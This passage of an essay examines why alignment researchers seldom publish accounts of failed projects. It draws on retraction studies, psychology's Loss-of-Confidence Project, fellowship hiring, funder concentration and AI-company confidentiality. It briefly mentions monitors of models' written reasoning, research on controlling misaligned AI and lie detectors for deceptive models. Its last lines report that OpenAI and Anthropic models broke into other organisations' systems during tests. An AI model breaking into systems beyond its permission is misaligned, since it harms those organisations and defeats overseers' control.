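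When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers were getting 12.5% fewer citations a year five or more years after the retraction. Nothing was wrong with those papers, so other scientists had apparently lowered their opinion of the people who wrote them. When the authors had reported the error, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss of citations, and may even have gained some at first. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations in both cases.

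The results do not show that coming forward removes the penalty, because self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. An author who mixed up two data files is more likely to contact the journal than one who invented the data. Only 22% of the retractions were self-reported, and those authors may have come forward because they expected sympathy. The pattern fits the worked example, in which a convincing explanation protects its author, but self-reporting was not randomly assigned.

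Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found in *The career effects of scandal* (2017) that after faculty members had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted articles fell by about 10%. They consider this consistent with scientists concluding that the earlier work had been mediocre all along. On that reading, scientists behaved as the first premise describes.

The penalty also falls unevenly within a team. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) looked at retracted papers with several authors, excluding self-reported cases. Eminent authors lost few or no citations to their earlier work, while less established authors lost a substantial number, and more if a co-author was eminent. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because outsiders can't see who made the mistake, so they blame the person they know least about. The researchers add that eminent scientists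 can fare worse than others when the cause is fraud and the culprit is obvious, which is what Azoulay and colleagues found.

Junior authors are also the most likely to leave. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) traced more than 14,000 authors of retracted papers. Of those who eventually stopped publishing, 46% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors who had first published no more than three years earlier were much more likely to stop. Because many young scientists leave research anyway, the study also matched 2,743 of the authors with similar people who had no retraction. Those with retractions still left earlier, and the gap was larger when the retraction drew more public attention. Authors whose papers contained honest mistakes were less likely to leave around the time of the retraction than those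 guilty of misconduct or plagiarism. Authors who stayed in publishing kept and gained more collaborators than their matches did.

A retraction is much more serious than a post-mortem. More than half of the retractions in that study involved misconduct or plagiarism. A team that admits its lie detector stuck at a 12% error rate isn't withdrawing any claim, and nobody has reason to suspect it of anything worse than a poor choice of project. A failed replication might be a closer parallel, and *Self-correction in science* notes that it seems to affect a paper's citations much less than retraction does, if at all. The retraction studies probably overstate how much a post-mortem would damage a team's reputation. Their more useful lesson for alignment is that junior people on a team led by someone famous have the most reason to worry.

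Citations also don't measure the stress of admitting an error, which can deter researchers too. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 researchers whose papers had been retracted because of data-handling errors, and found that retraction was extremely stressful. Researchers can dread telling colleagues about a failure even when they know those colleagues will be kind.

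### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

A group of psychologists tried to find out what would happen if admitting a mistake earned a publication. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) traces the idea to a public statement by Dana Carney, who had co-written a well-known paper on "power poses" and no longer believed in the effect. The organisers invited psychologists to submit statements about their own published findings. Contributors must have lost confidence in their main result because of a flaw in the theory or method, and had to take responsibility for it. Failed replications by other people did not count. Everyone who submitted a statement would become a co-author of the resulting paper.

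The reaction on social media was overwhelmingly positive, and the project's website received about 4,700 page views. By July 2018, after about eight months, the organisers had statements about six studies. They posted a draft of their paper, reopened the call and received seven more, for a total of 13.

The statements are frank. Julia Strand had reported that a pulsing circle on a screen made speech less tiring to follow, then found that a timing error in her program had produced the effect. Simine Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and chosen the ones that made the best story. Tal Yarkoni called most of the conclusions of one of his papers "absurd on their face". Seven of the 13 authors or teams described some form of choosing analyses after seeing the data. An outsider could not have discovered most of this from the published papers, which is the best argument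 for asking authors instead of relying on critics.

Seven of the statements were about papers published in 2010 or earlier, one of them in 1992. By the time those authors spoke up, their papers were no longer likely to decide whether they got a job. A confession about a project that ended last month would be more likely to hurt someone now applying for a fellowship.

The organisers also ran an anonymous survey open to researchers in any field, which 316 people completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Among those who had lost confidence, 56% blamed a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers, and 28% took primary responsibility. Only 17% said their loss of confidence was on the public record in any form, and they had mostly mentioned it in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, with no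 link from the original article.

The people who had not gone public could give several reasons.

| Reason for not going public | Share giving it |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| Unnecessary, because the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
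| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Worry about other people's opinions came last. If these answers are accurate, reputation is a real reason for silence, but doubt matters far more. Yet the two may be hard to separate. In the worked example, a researcher who can't explain a failure convincingly loses most by admitting it. Someone who says "I'm not sure enough" may mean that the evidence is inconclusive, or that it would be embarrassing to announce a failure and then be unable to answer the obvious questions.

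Some free-text answers were blunter. *The Loss-of-Confidence Project*, Rohrer's slides about the work, quotes one respondent who wrote "Would hurt my career plans". Another needed published papers to get a doctorate and described a supervisor who pressed for questionable methods. But Rohrer also cites a 2018 study by Hosseini and colleagues, in which researchers who had retracted their own papers reported that their fears for their reputations had been unfounded. That is encouraging, though researchers who expected a retraction to ruin them presumably did not retract.

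The survey's percentages can't be applied to scientists in general, because the organisers advertised it on Facebook pages, mailing lists and Twitter, and people who had already lost faith in a finding may have been more eager to answer. Even so, about 12% of the respondents (38 people) had a case that met the open call's strict conditions, and Rohrer and colleagues conclude that hundreds or even thousands of researchers could have sent in a statement. Many of them probably hadn't heard of the call, but it removed two obstacles, the lack of a venue and the lack of credit, and still drew only 13 statements. A new journal for alignment post-mortems is therefore likely to receive few at first.

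### Hiring in alignment

Alignment is a small field, so many failures are hard to hide from insiders. Someone choosing between two applicants has often met their supervisors and may have heard how the last project went. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning therefore applies among insiders. Outsiders, such as a student in another country or a researcher moving over from physics, can't tell whether there was anything to report. If reputation drives behaviour, we would expect alignment researchers to be fairly open in private and quiet in public. That would fit the field's habit of sharing ideas in semi-public notes and messages, though convenience would explain the habit just as well.

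Fear for reputation is a weak explanation when a prominent programme ends without a public account of why. Everyone who might hire its leaders already knows that the work stopped. An account would tell them only the reasons, and without one they may well assume reasons worse than the real ones.

The explanation is more plausible for newcomers. Many enter the field through fellowships such as MATS, which give them a few months to work with an established researcher, and they compete for their next position on what they produced in that time. Many capable people will have nothing finished by then. In the worked example, the penalty for admitting a failure rose from four points to six when the share with nothing finished rose from half to four-fifths. A fellow whose idea failed in week nine can truthfully say that the work is continuing, and a stranger reading the application can't distinguish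 that fellow from one whose idea is still promising.

A sensible research fellow may avoid having a failure to report by choosing a project that can hardly fail, as Wentworth's imaginary Bob does. If fellowships reward any finished paper over an ambitious attempt, there will be fewer post-mortems because there will be fewer failures worth describing. Candid reporting at the end of a project wouldn't fix this, because the reward affects what people choose to work on in the first place.

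Organisers could require every fellow to file a short public report, whatever the outcome. Fellows who could not explain a failure would then be unable to hide that by staying silent. In the example, their rating would drop from 44% to 32%, while fellows with a well-explained failure would still rate 65%. Yet 15 of the 47 people whose rating dropped are strong researchers who happen not to know what went wrong. Selection panels could reduce the harm by treating "we don't know why" as a respectable answer. It would also help if reports set out how hard the problem had looked at the start.

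Senior people risk the least by being candid about a failure, but they also have to consider their co-authors. The leader of a well-known team has a record that one failure won't erase. The fellow who ran the experiments has less of a record to rely on, and if the evidence from retractions carries over, readers will tend to blame the fellow. A considerate leader might therefore keep quiet for the fellow's sake. In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, more people mentioned their co-authors' feelings than their own image. The leader can reduce the risk to the fellow by stating who chose the aim and the method. Writing "I picked this problem, and the experiments were sound" does an established researcher little harm and could matter a great deal to someone looking for a first job.

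There is little first-hand testimony from alignment researchers. Ngo's admissions about OpenAI show that career concerns influenced what one well-placed researcher was willing to support, but they were not about a failed project of his own, and he made them after leaving the company. People who keep quiet to protect a job are unlikely to say so publicly, so the lack of testimony is weak evidence either way. Redwood Research's correction of its own claims was received favourably, which counts against the fear of reputational harm, although Redwood was already established when it published the correction.

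The evidence from psychology may overstate or understate the risk alignment researchers take by admitting failure. Psychologists who lose confidence in a finding often have to admit that they analysed the data badly, or even that they hid some of it. An alignment team usually has to admit only that it failed to solve a hard problem, which ought to be easier. On the other hand, a third of Fetterman and Sassenberg's respondents had tenure, and psychologists had been arguing for years about how to treat people whose findings failed. Alignment researchers often work on short contracts and have few possible employers, some of which they may have to criticise to explain what went wrong. But they can move into better-paid engineering work, which makes losing a research job less serious.

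Researchers could test directly and cheaply whether candour hurts applicants. They could give fellowship selectors pairs of applications that are identical except that one has an unexplained six-month gap and the other links to a candid account of a project that failed in that period. If selectors preferred to interview the candid applicant, fellowship organisers could publish the result and tell applicants that leaving a gap unexplained hurts their chances. If selectors preferred the applicant with the gap, the fear that candour hurts applicants would be justified, and it would be unfair to ask junior researchers to be candid until selectors changed how they choose.

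## Dependence on funders

Many alignment teams outside the AI companies depend on fixed-term grants, so funders decide whether their work continues. This arguably discourages the teams from reporting failures. A funder renews a grant if it sees progress, it hears about progress mainly from the team, and the team has few other funders to turn to. A team that publishes a failure therefore risks its own income to help others.

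Nobody has to threaten anyone for this to work. But each step is true of some teams and false of others.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with rough figures for what most of them gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

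| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
| Seven others | $32M | $138M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

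These shares are approximate. Some funders give through others, so the totals count some money twice. The totals cover policy work and training as well as alignment research, and they leave out spending by companies and governments. The 2025 total also omits Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, because Manifund has no figure for its giving in 2025 alone.

Some of the alternatives depend on the same donors. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only funder until Moskovitz joined him in 2026, and Moskovitz is paying for 46% of the grants recommended in that year's main round. SFF's grants are also much smaller than Coefficient's. In 2025 SFF gave about $34 million to 89 organisations, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, or roughly $380,000 each, while Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million. A team that lost a Coefficient grant of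 that size would need four or five average SFF grants to replace it, and SFF rarely gives an organisation more than one in a round.

Well-known organisations have more funders to choose from. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and two others as the nonprofit's main supporters. FAR.AI probably wouldn't lose them all over one failed project, unless the smaller funders follow the largest. Theorists have fewer potential funders. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reported in 2024 that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, fell below Open Philanthropy's bar for funding.

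Coefficient Giving wants more funders to enter the field, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If so, some good teams can't get money from the main funder even when their work succeeds, and those teams have the most reason to worry about what everyone else thinks.

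### What funders pay for

Funders don't always insist on progress. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, published his doubts about the theory of reasoning and decision-making that MIRI was then trying to build. He thought a mature version had about a 10% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI. He still wanted to fund some of it, because few others would and because more work would show whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

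Dewey also had information that MIRI had not selected for him. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. The funder's staff had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research. MIRI's staff commented on his draft, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied publicly. A grantee whose funder has already published this much doubt has less to lose by admitting that the work is going badly. But Dewey was forecasting that a line of research would not help, which is easier than explaining why one's own programme failed.

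Grantmakers now have far less time for each dollar they grant. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. To move this fast, it has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

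Twelve days is too short for seven professors to review five papers. By Manifund's count, 43 people work on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, or one for every $23 million Coefficient expects to give this year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal from Coefficient's staff, says they closed one call for proposals because they lacked the capacity to run it alongside their other work. Grantmakers with little time must rely more on a team's reputation and what it tells them, so this part of the argument is stronger than it was in 2017.

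However, funding is now easier to find. Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals, but it believes the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A capable team that closes a failed programme and proposes a better one should therefore have a good chance of funding. If fear of funders is the main reason post-mortems are rare, they should become more common as funding grows. Nobody can check this without a count of programmes that ended.

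Coefficient's largest recent grants suggest that it gives more weight to who the researchers are than to the results of their earlier programmes. It gave $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whose debate proposal is among those Ngo thinks stalled. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had publicly corrected its own claims in 2022. They praised Redwood's later work, including its research on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. The correction may have helped or hurt Redwood a little, but it didn't end the grantmakers' support.

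Funders sometimes react to what a grantee says in public. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth over public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". SFF did not cite any failed research, but a cautious grantee might still conclude that it is safer to say less.

### Telling the funder and telling everyone

A team can tell its funder everything about a failed project without publishing any of it. The funder then has what it needs to decide on the next grant, but other researchers learn nothing. Such a team can't be staying silent to mislead that funder, so if dependence on funders explains its silence, the team must be worried about how other potential funders would react.

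Suppose one funder supplies 70% of a team's budget and several small ones supply the rest. Learning of a failure would make each of them 20 percentage points less likely to renew. If none of them knows, publishing costs the team an expected 20% of its budget. If the main funder already knows, publishing costs only

0.30 × 20% = 6%.

Concentrated funding gives teams that privately tell their main funder about failures less reason to stay silent in public, although people usually cite it as a reason for silence. The main funder already knows about the failure, and there are few others to hide it from. If that funder supplied the whole budget, publishing a post-mortem would cost the team no funding.

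The argument is much stronger for teams that have not told their funders about the failure. Yet a funder is harder to fool than an employer reading a stranger's application, because it knows that the grant existed and when the work was due. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the funder should treat a vague final report as bad news, but a grantmaker with $23 million a year to award may not have time to read the report closely.

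How often alignment researchers hide failures from funders is unknown. Some frank testimony comes from foreign aid, where the charity Engineers Without Borders (EWB) Canada publishes accounts of failed projects. A contributor to its *2013 EWB Failure Report* (2013) describes a $50,000 computer lab that was benefiting nobody in the school or the community a year after the project began. The contributor had not mentioned this in the nonprofit's quarterly board meetings or in the holiday email to the donors who had paid for the lab. The failure went unreported in private as well as in public, and fundraising was at least part of the context.

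A foundation giving millions can ask for a confidential briefing, but someone giving $500 has to rely on what the organisation publishes. Public grant records don't help small donors much. According to Manifund, Coefficient's database leaves out the Resolution grant, and the last narrative report from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, covered grants up to March 2024.

### MIRI and its donors

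In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that its main research push had largely failed (MIRI 2020). It had already received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others, and in the same update it announced another $563,000 from SFF. These contributions totaled about $6.9 million, against spending of slightly over $7.4 million. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter.

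This is consistent with secure funding making candour possible. But MIRI said it skipped the fundraiser both because it had received strong support and because its research was in transition, and it preferred to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans. So the failure did delay its fundraising, but MIRI had enough money to wait. An organisation with three months' cash would have had to ask anyway, and would have been tempted to describe its work more hopefully.

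Most of the money arrived before MIRI's admission, so it doesn't show how funders responded. Grants in the following years would be better evidence, although they would also reflect what MIRI chose to do next. MIRI's leaders may also be willing to say unwelcome things regardless of their finances.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser is a more direct test, because this time MIRI was asking for money. A reader of the fundraising post asked which past projects had failed, how MIRI had divided its budget among them, and what they showed about the team's competence. An employee, speaking personally, replied that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee found the lessons hard to generalise, but said that projects seemed to need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large or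 vague ones. The employee half-apologised for how useless this might sound.

The argument about funders does not hold for MIRI, since someone there wrote this under a request for money. MIRI could accept this because, as the employee had already explained, it looks for donors who will pay for a range of unusual attempts, knowing that many will fail and hoping for an occasional great success. In the employee's view, donors who want to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less.

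Even so, the reply falls well short of a post-mortem. A reader can't tell from it what the push was meant to achieve or why it produced nothing. It is also unclear from the dates whether this was the programme that MIRI had given up on in December 2020. Donors who don't ask for a justification make a failure easy to admit, but they also give the recipient little reason to explain it. The reader who pressed for answers pointed out that other organisations with equally varied projects have to answer such questions to get funded. On that view, demanding funders can make organisations more candid, provided they ask about failures and don't punish every one they hear of.

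### Charities that publish their failures

EWB Canada has published failure reports since 2008. Its *2010 Failure Report* (2010) collected nine stories from across the organisation, and it was still publishing them a decade after the first, with its *2017 Failure Report* (2018). No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the reports raised or lowered its donations. The charity would probably have stopped if they were losing it a lot of money, but we can't conclude more than that from the fact that it continued.

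Engineers Without Borders won approval for its candour from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advises donors. GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Engineers Without Borders earns “Notable” distinction* called disclosing a failure the simplest thing a group could do that was guaranteed to improve GiveWell's view of it. GiveWell particularly liked that staff admitted to misreading their surroundings instead of complaining that they had raised too little money. Coefficient, alignment's main funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, so it has roots in an organisation that publicly rewarded candour. The reward in this case was praise, though, and a team that needs to pay salaries may want a firmer commitment of funding.

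Studies of donations in related situations have had mixed results. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency boosts donations even for struggling charities, study finds* covers work by Erica Harris and Daniel Neely (2018), who linked openness to higher donations and thought that charities that address a fraud early can limit the damage. But well-run charities may be both more open and better at raising money, which could explain the link. *Does voluntary disclosure matter when organizations violate stakeholder trust?* avoids this problem by using an experiment, and found that voluntarily disclosing a scandal did not effectively repair people's intentions to give. A scandal is much worse than a failed research project, so neither result applies directly.

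*You did what with my donation?* (Washington State University, 2019) describes three studies in which participants gave $1 to a specific project. Those who learned that their money had gone to a different worthy project gave less afterwards. An alignment team that abandons its stated aim halfway through a grant has done something similar, and might reasonably fear the same reaction. But donors who choose a single project may feel more betrayed than a professional grantmaker who funds hundreds and expects some to change. The team can also ask its funder before changing course.

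Publishing failures doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. The foreword to EWB Canada's *2012 Failure Report* notes that similar failures recurred year after year. Contributors repeatedly described trouble understanding conditions in the field and poor communication between the head office and volunteer teams. They worked for one organisation and had access to the earlier reports. Alignment researchers are spread across many groups and would probably do no better unless it was someone's job to pass the lessons on.

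### What a funder gains from a public failure

A published failure can embarrass the people who chose to fund it and help opponents. Devex's *Canadian NGO seeks to learn from failures* reports that Madeleine Bunting of the Guardian considered EWB's report risky because it gave material to aid sceptics, though she thought the risk worth taking. Coefficient is looking for outside donors who will give more than $250,000 a year, and a list of discontinued programmes might put some of them off.

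Some funders have reported their failures anyway. The Northwest Area Foundation published its own report on Community Ventures, an anti-poverty programme that Nonprofit Quarterly judged a failure because it overrode the way local people governed themselves. By then, two other analyses had come out and residents had protested, so the foundation had little left to hide. Funders of alignment research rarely face protests from the people their projects let down.

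A large funder has a strong practical reason to want failures published. In the earlier example, one month spent on a post-mortem saved twenty other teams six months between them. A funder that pays for 54% of those teams gets back

0.54 × 6 = 3.2 team-months

for each month it spends on the write-up. It comes out ahead as long as it supports more than a sixth of the teams. For a funder with 3.5% of the field, which is roughly SFF's share of the 2026 total, the saving is about 0.2 months and the write-up isn't worth buying on these grounds alone. The calculation treats a share of the money as a share of the teams, and EWB's experience suggests that readers would waste more time than it allows. Even if only half the benefit survived, Coefficient would still gain.

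A funder could capture much of that gain by sharing accounts of failed projects privately among its grantees. This would leave out students choosing a subject, researchers at companies and anyone funded by someone else. The people judging what went wrong would also all depend on the same funder.

Funders also have records that the rest of the field lacks, namely the original proposals and the date each grant ended. Coefficient could publish the stated aim and outcome of every alignment grant that closed in a given year. This would be far less than a post-mortem, but other people could then ask for one.

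Funders could also remove most of the risk to the grantee by hearing the whole story in private and deciding on renewal before paying the team to write a public account. The published version then couldn't affect that decision. An extra month's pay would add about 4% to the cost of a two-year grant.

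## Confidentiality at AI companies

Researchers at AI companies rarely depend on outside grants, but they usually need permission to publish. "Confidentiality" covers several restraints that work differently. A company can review papers before release, protect its trade secrets, and bind people by contract while they work there and after they leave. It may also fear what customers, regulators or a court would make of an admission. (Some research is secret because it is dangerous rather than because it is valuable, which is a separate matter.)

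To compare these restraints, suppose the imaginary lie-detector team worked at a company and wanted to publish one sentence: "We spent three years on a lie detector for language models, aimed for an error rate below 1%, and stopped at 12%." This sentence gives the aim and the outcome, two of the five things a candid account needs, without naming a model or a technique.

### Publication review

Company reviewers can block any sentence in a researcher's draft. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would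 look, not whether it was right.

The same person said that review affects which projects people start, because few will put months into work they don't expect to get cleared. That probably discourages studies of AI's harms more than it discourages ambitious safety projects. A plan to build a lie detector, for example, makes the company look good. The project becomes embarrassing only if it fails, and by then the team has already done the work.

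The Financial Times reported similar changes at Google DeepMind in April 2025. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays their claims that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

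A post-mortem would still be useful after a six-month embargo. Even if half of the wasted work in the earlier example happened during the embargo, the post-mortem would save other teams three months.

An outright block is more serious, but its likelihood depends on which model the team used. A report that a safety method failed on Gemini could be taken as evidence that Gemini is unsafe. Testing a rival's model might not help, since DeepMind also held back work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A team that wants to be free to report failure would do better to run at least some of its experiments on an openly available model. DeepMind's interpretability team has published negative results about its own methods, so the company's reviewers don't block every disappointing result.

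In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore cites a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, criticised his team's direction in an internal farewell message. Soon afterwards, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. If managers applied that standard to alignment, it would count against post-mortems, which often describe problems that their authors could not solve.

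All of this is testimony, much of it anonymous and some second-hand. It shows that reviewers care about the company's image, but includes no case in which they stopped a team from explaining why a safety programme had failed.

### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy protects information that rivals could use, especially the designs of new models. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,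 OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

The dispute was not about a failed project, and a rival would learn almost nothing from the sentence about the lie detector. But sometimes the cause of a failure is a secret. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A team might spend two years building such a monitor, and its company might then adopt a model design that writes out much less of its reasoning. The team could announce that the monitor no longer works, but it could not explain why without describing the design, and readers might conclude that the team had built a poor monitor.

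California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), an AI safety law enacted in September 2025, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A post-mortem could similarly say that the main cause of a failure involves an unreleased model design. Readers couldn't check that, but they would know not to blame the monitor.

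### Employment and exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox reporter who had seen it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

After Vox published the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never used it. On 23 May the company confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner, according to NBC Los Angeles.

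A ban on criticism would probably have allowed the sentence about the lie detector, but adding that the company had refused the team the computers it needed would have been risky. Such a ban would therefore bias the causes that former staff give for a failure, since they could safely blame their method or their own mistakes but not their employer.

OpenAI's ban on criticism by former employees can't explain the silence of people who still work at a company, or much of the silence at OpenAI since it dropped the ban in 2024. Ngo's criticisms of decisions there suggest that former employees now have more freedom to speak, although they must still keep trade secrets. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes non-compete clauses that keep some departing DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year. Those clauses don't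 restrict what people can say about a failed project.

### Customers, regulators and courts

A company that is free to admit a failure may still worry that the admission will be used against it in a lawsuit. If a deceptive model later cost a customer money, the customer's lawyers could quote the 12% error rate to show that the company had known its detector was unreliable. That would give the company's lawyers a reason to object even to the general sentence. There is little direct evidence that this fear has stopped a post-mortem, though the former OpenAI employee remembered legal staff among the reviewers.

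False reassurance also carries a legal risk. SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a framework for managing these risks, and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that had listed the lie detector as an important safeguard would probably have to give some public reason for dropping it, but the company could stay silent if the detector had never left the research stage.

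The law's whistleblower provisions don't require or protect a public post-mortem either. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

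LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that any employee, but not a contractor, is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the government. An engineer could tell the attorney general that her company was still promoting a detector it knew did not work. The law would not protect her if she posted the same account on a public forum. If the company had ended the project, she would have no violation to report. The public might not learn much from her report, because the law exempts reports by covered employees from California's public records act.

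Critics want the law to go further. LawAI considers the $10,000 penalty for violating whistleblower protections too small to deter a large developer, though employees can also sue. San Francisco Public Press quotes a critic who complained that the final text covered only certain staff and certain threats. Even a much broader law of this type would be a poor way to get post-mortems, because whistleblower laws exist to expose danger or wrongdoing, and an honest attempt that failed usually involves neither.

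### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to steer and control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI set a four-year goal and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later, before the goal was met, both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

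Departing staff complained mainly about resources. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors. Most said the trouble worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board in briefly removing Altman and the team lost its most influential advocate, but one said it had been there from the start. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

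How badly OpenAI broke its promise is harder to judge than these complaints suggest. According to one source, it never told the team how the 20% would be spread over the four years. At an even rate, the team should have received

20% × 10/48 = 4.2%

of the secured computing power by the time it closed. On a schedule that gave it 1% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, which the source thought the wording allowed, ten months would have brought only about 0.8%. The team would have been far short of 20% in either case. The refused requests suggest a real shortage, but only the company's internal records could show its size.

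Kahn's sources said much less about the research itself. In December 2023, the team had published a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and Kahn describes the experiments as successful. One source said that the shortage of computing power had kept the team from trying more ambitious ideas. Kahn reports no complaint that the team had tried an idea and found it wrong.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to judging the research when they replied to Leike. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical ways to make future models safe. They may have thought the team's approach was unpromising, or wanted research that helped with the next product. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called their statement lengthy but vague.

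The public record from those ten months only partly meets the five tests. OpenAI stated the aim clearly, with a deadline. The December paper reported one result, but neither Leike's posts nor the company's reply, as Kahn quotes them, explained how much closer it had brought the team to that aim. Leike gave a plausible cause, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it. The company announced that the team's work would join its general safety research, with more testing of current models. Other researchers can examine the paper but can't check the claims about computing power. Former members may have assessed the work more fully since then.

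Secrecy explains less of this than it seems to. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Yet they talked about budgets and broken promises, which were more likely to embarrass OpenAI than a report that some experiments had disappointed. If fear of the company had decided what they disclosed, we would expect them to have talked about the experiments instead. A more likely reason is that the team had few research results to explain after ten months, and the people leaving cared most about how the company had treated the team. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left OpenAI by August, which would have made a joint account harder to write.

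### Why companies publish incident reports

Companies publish detailed accounts of some failures, which is a strong objection to the idea that confidentiality stops them from disclosing failures. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

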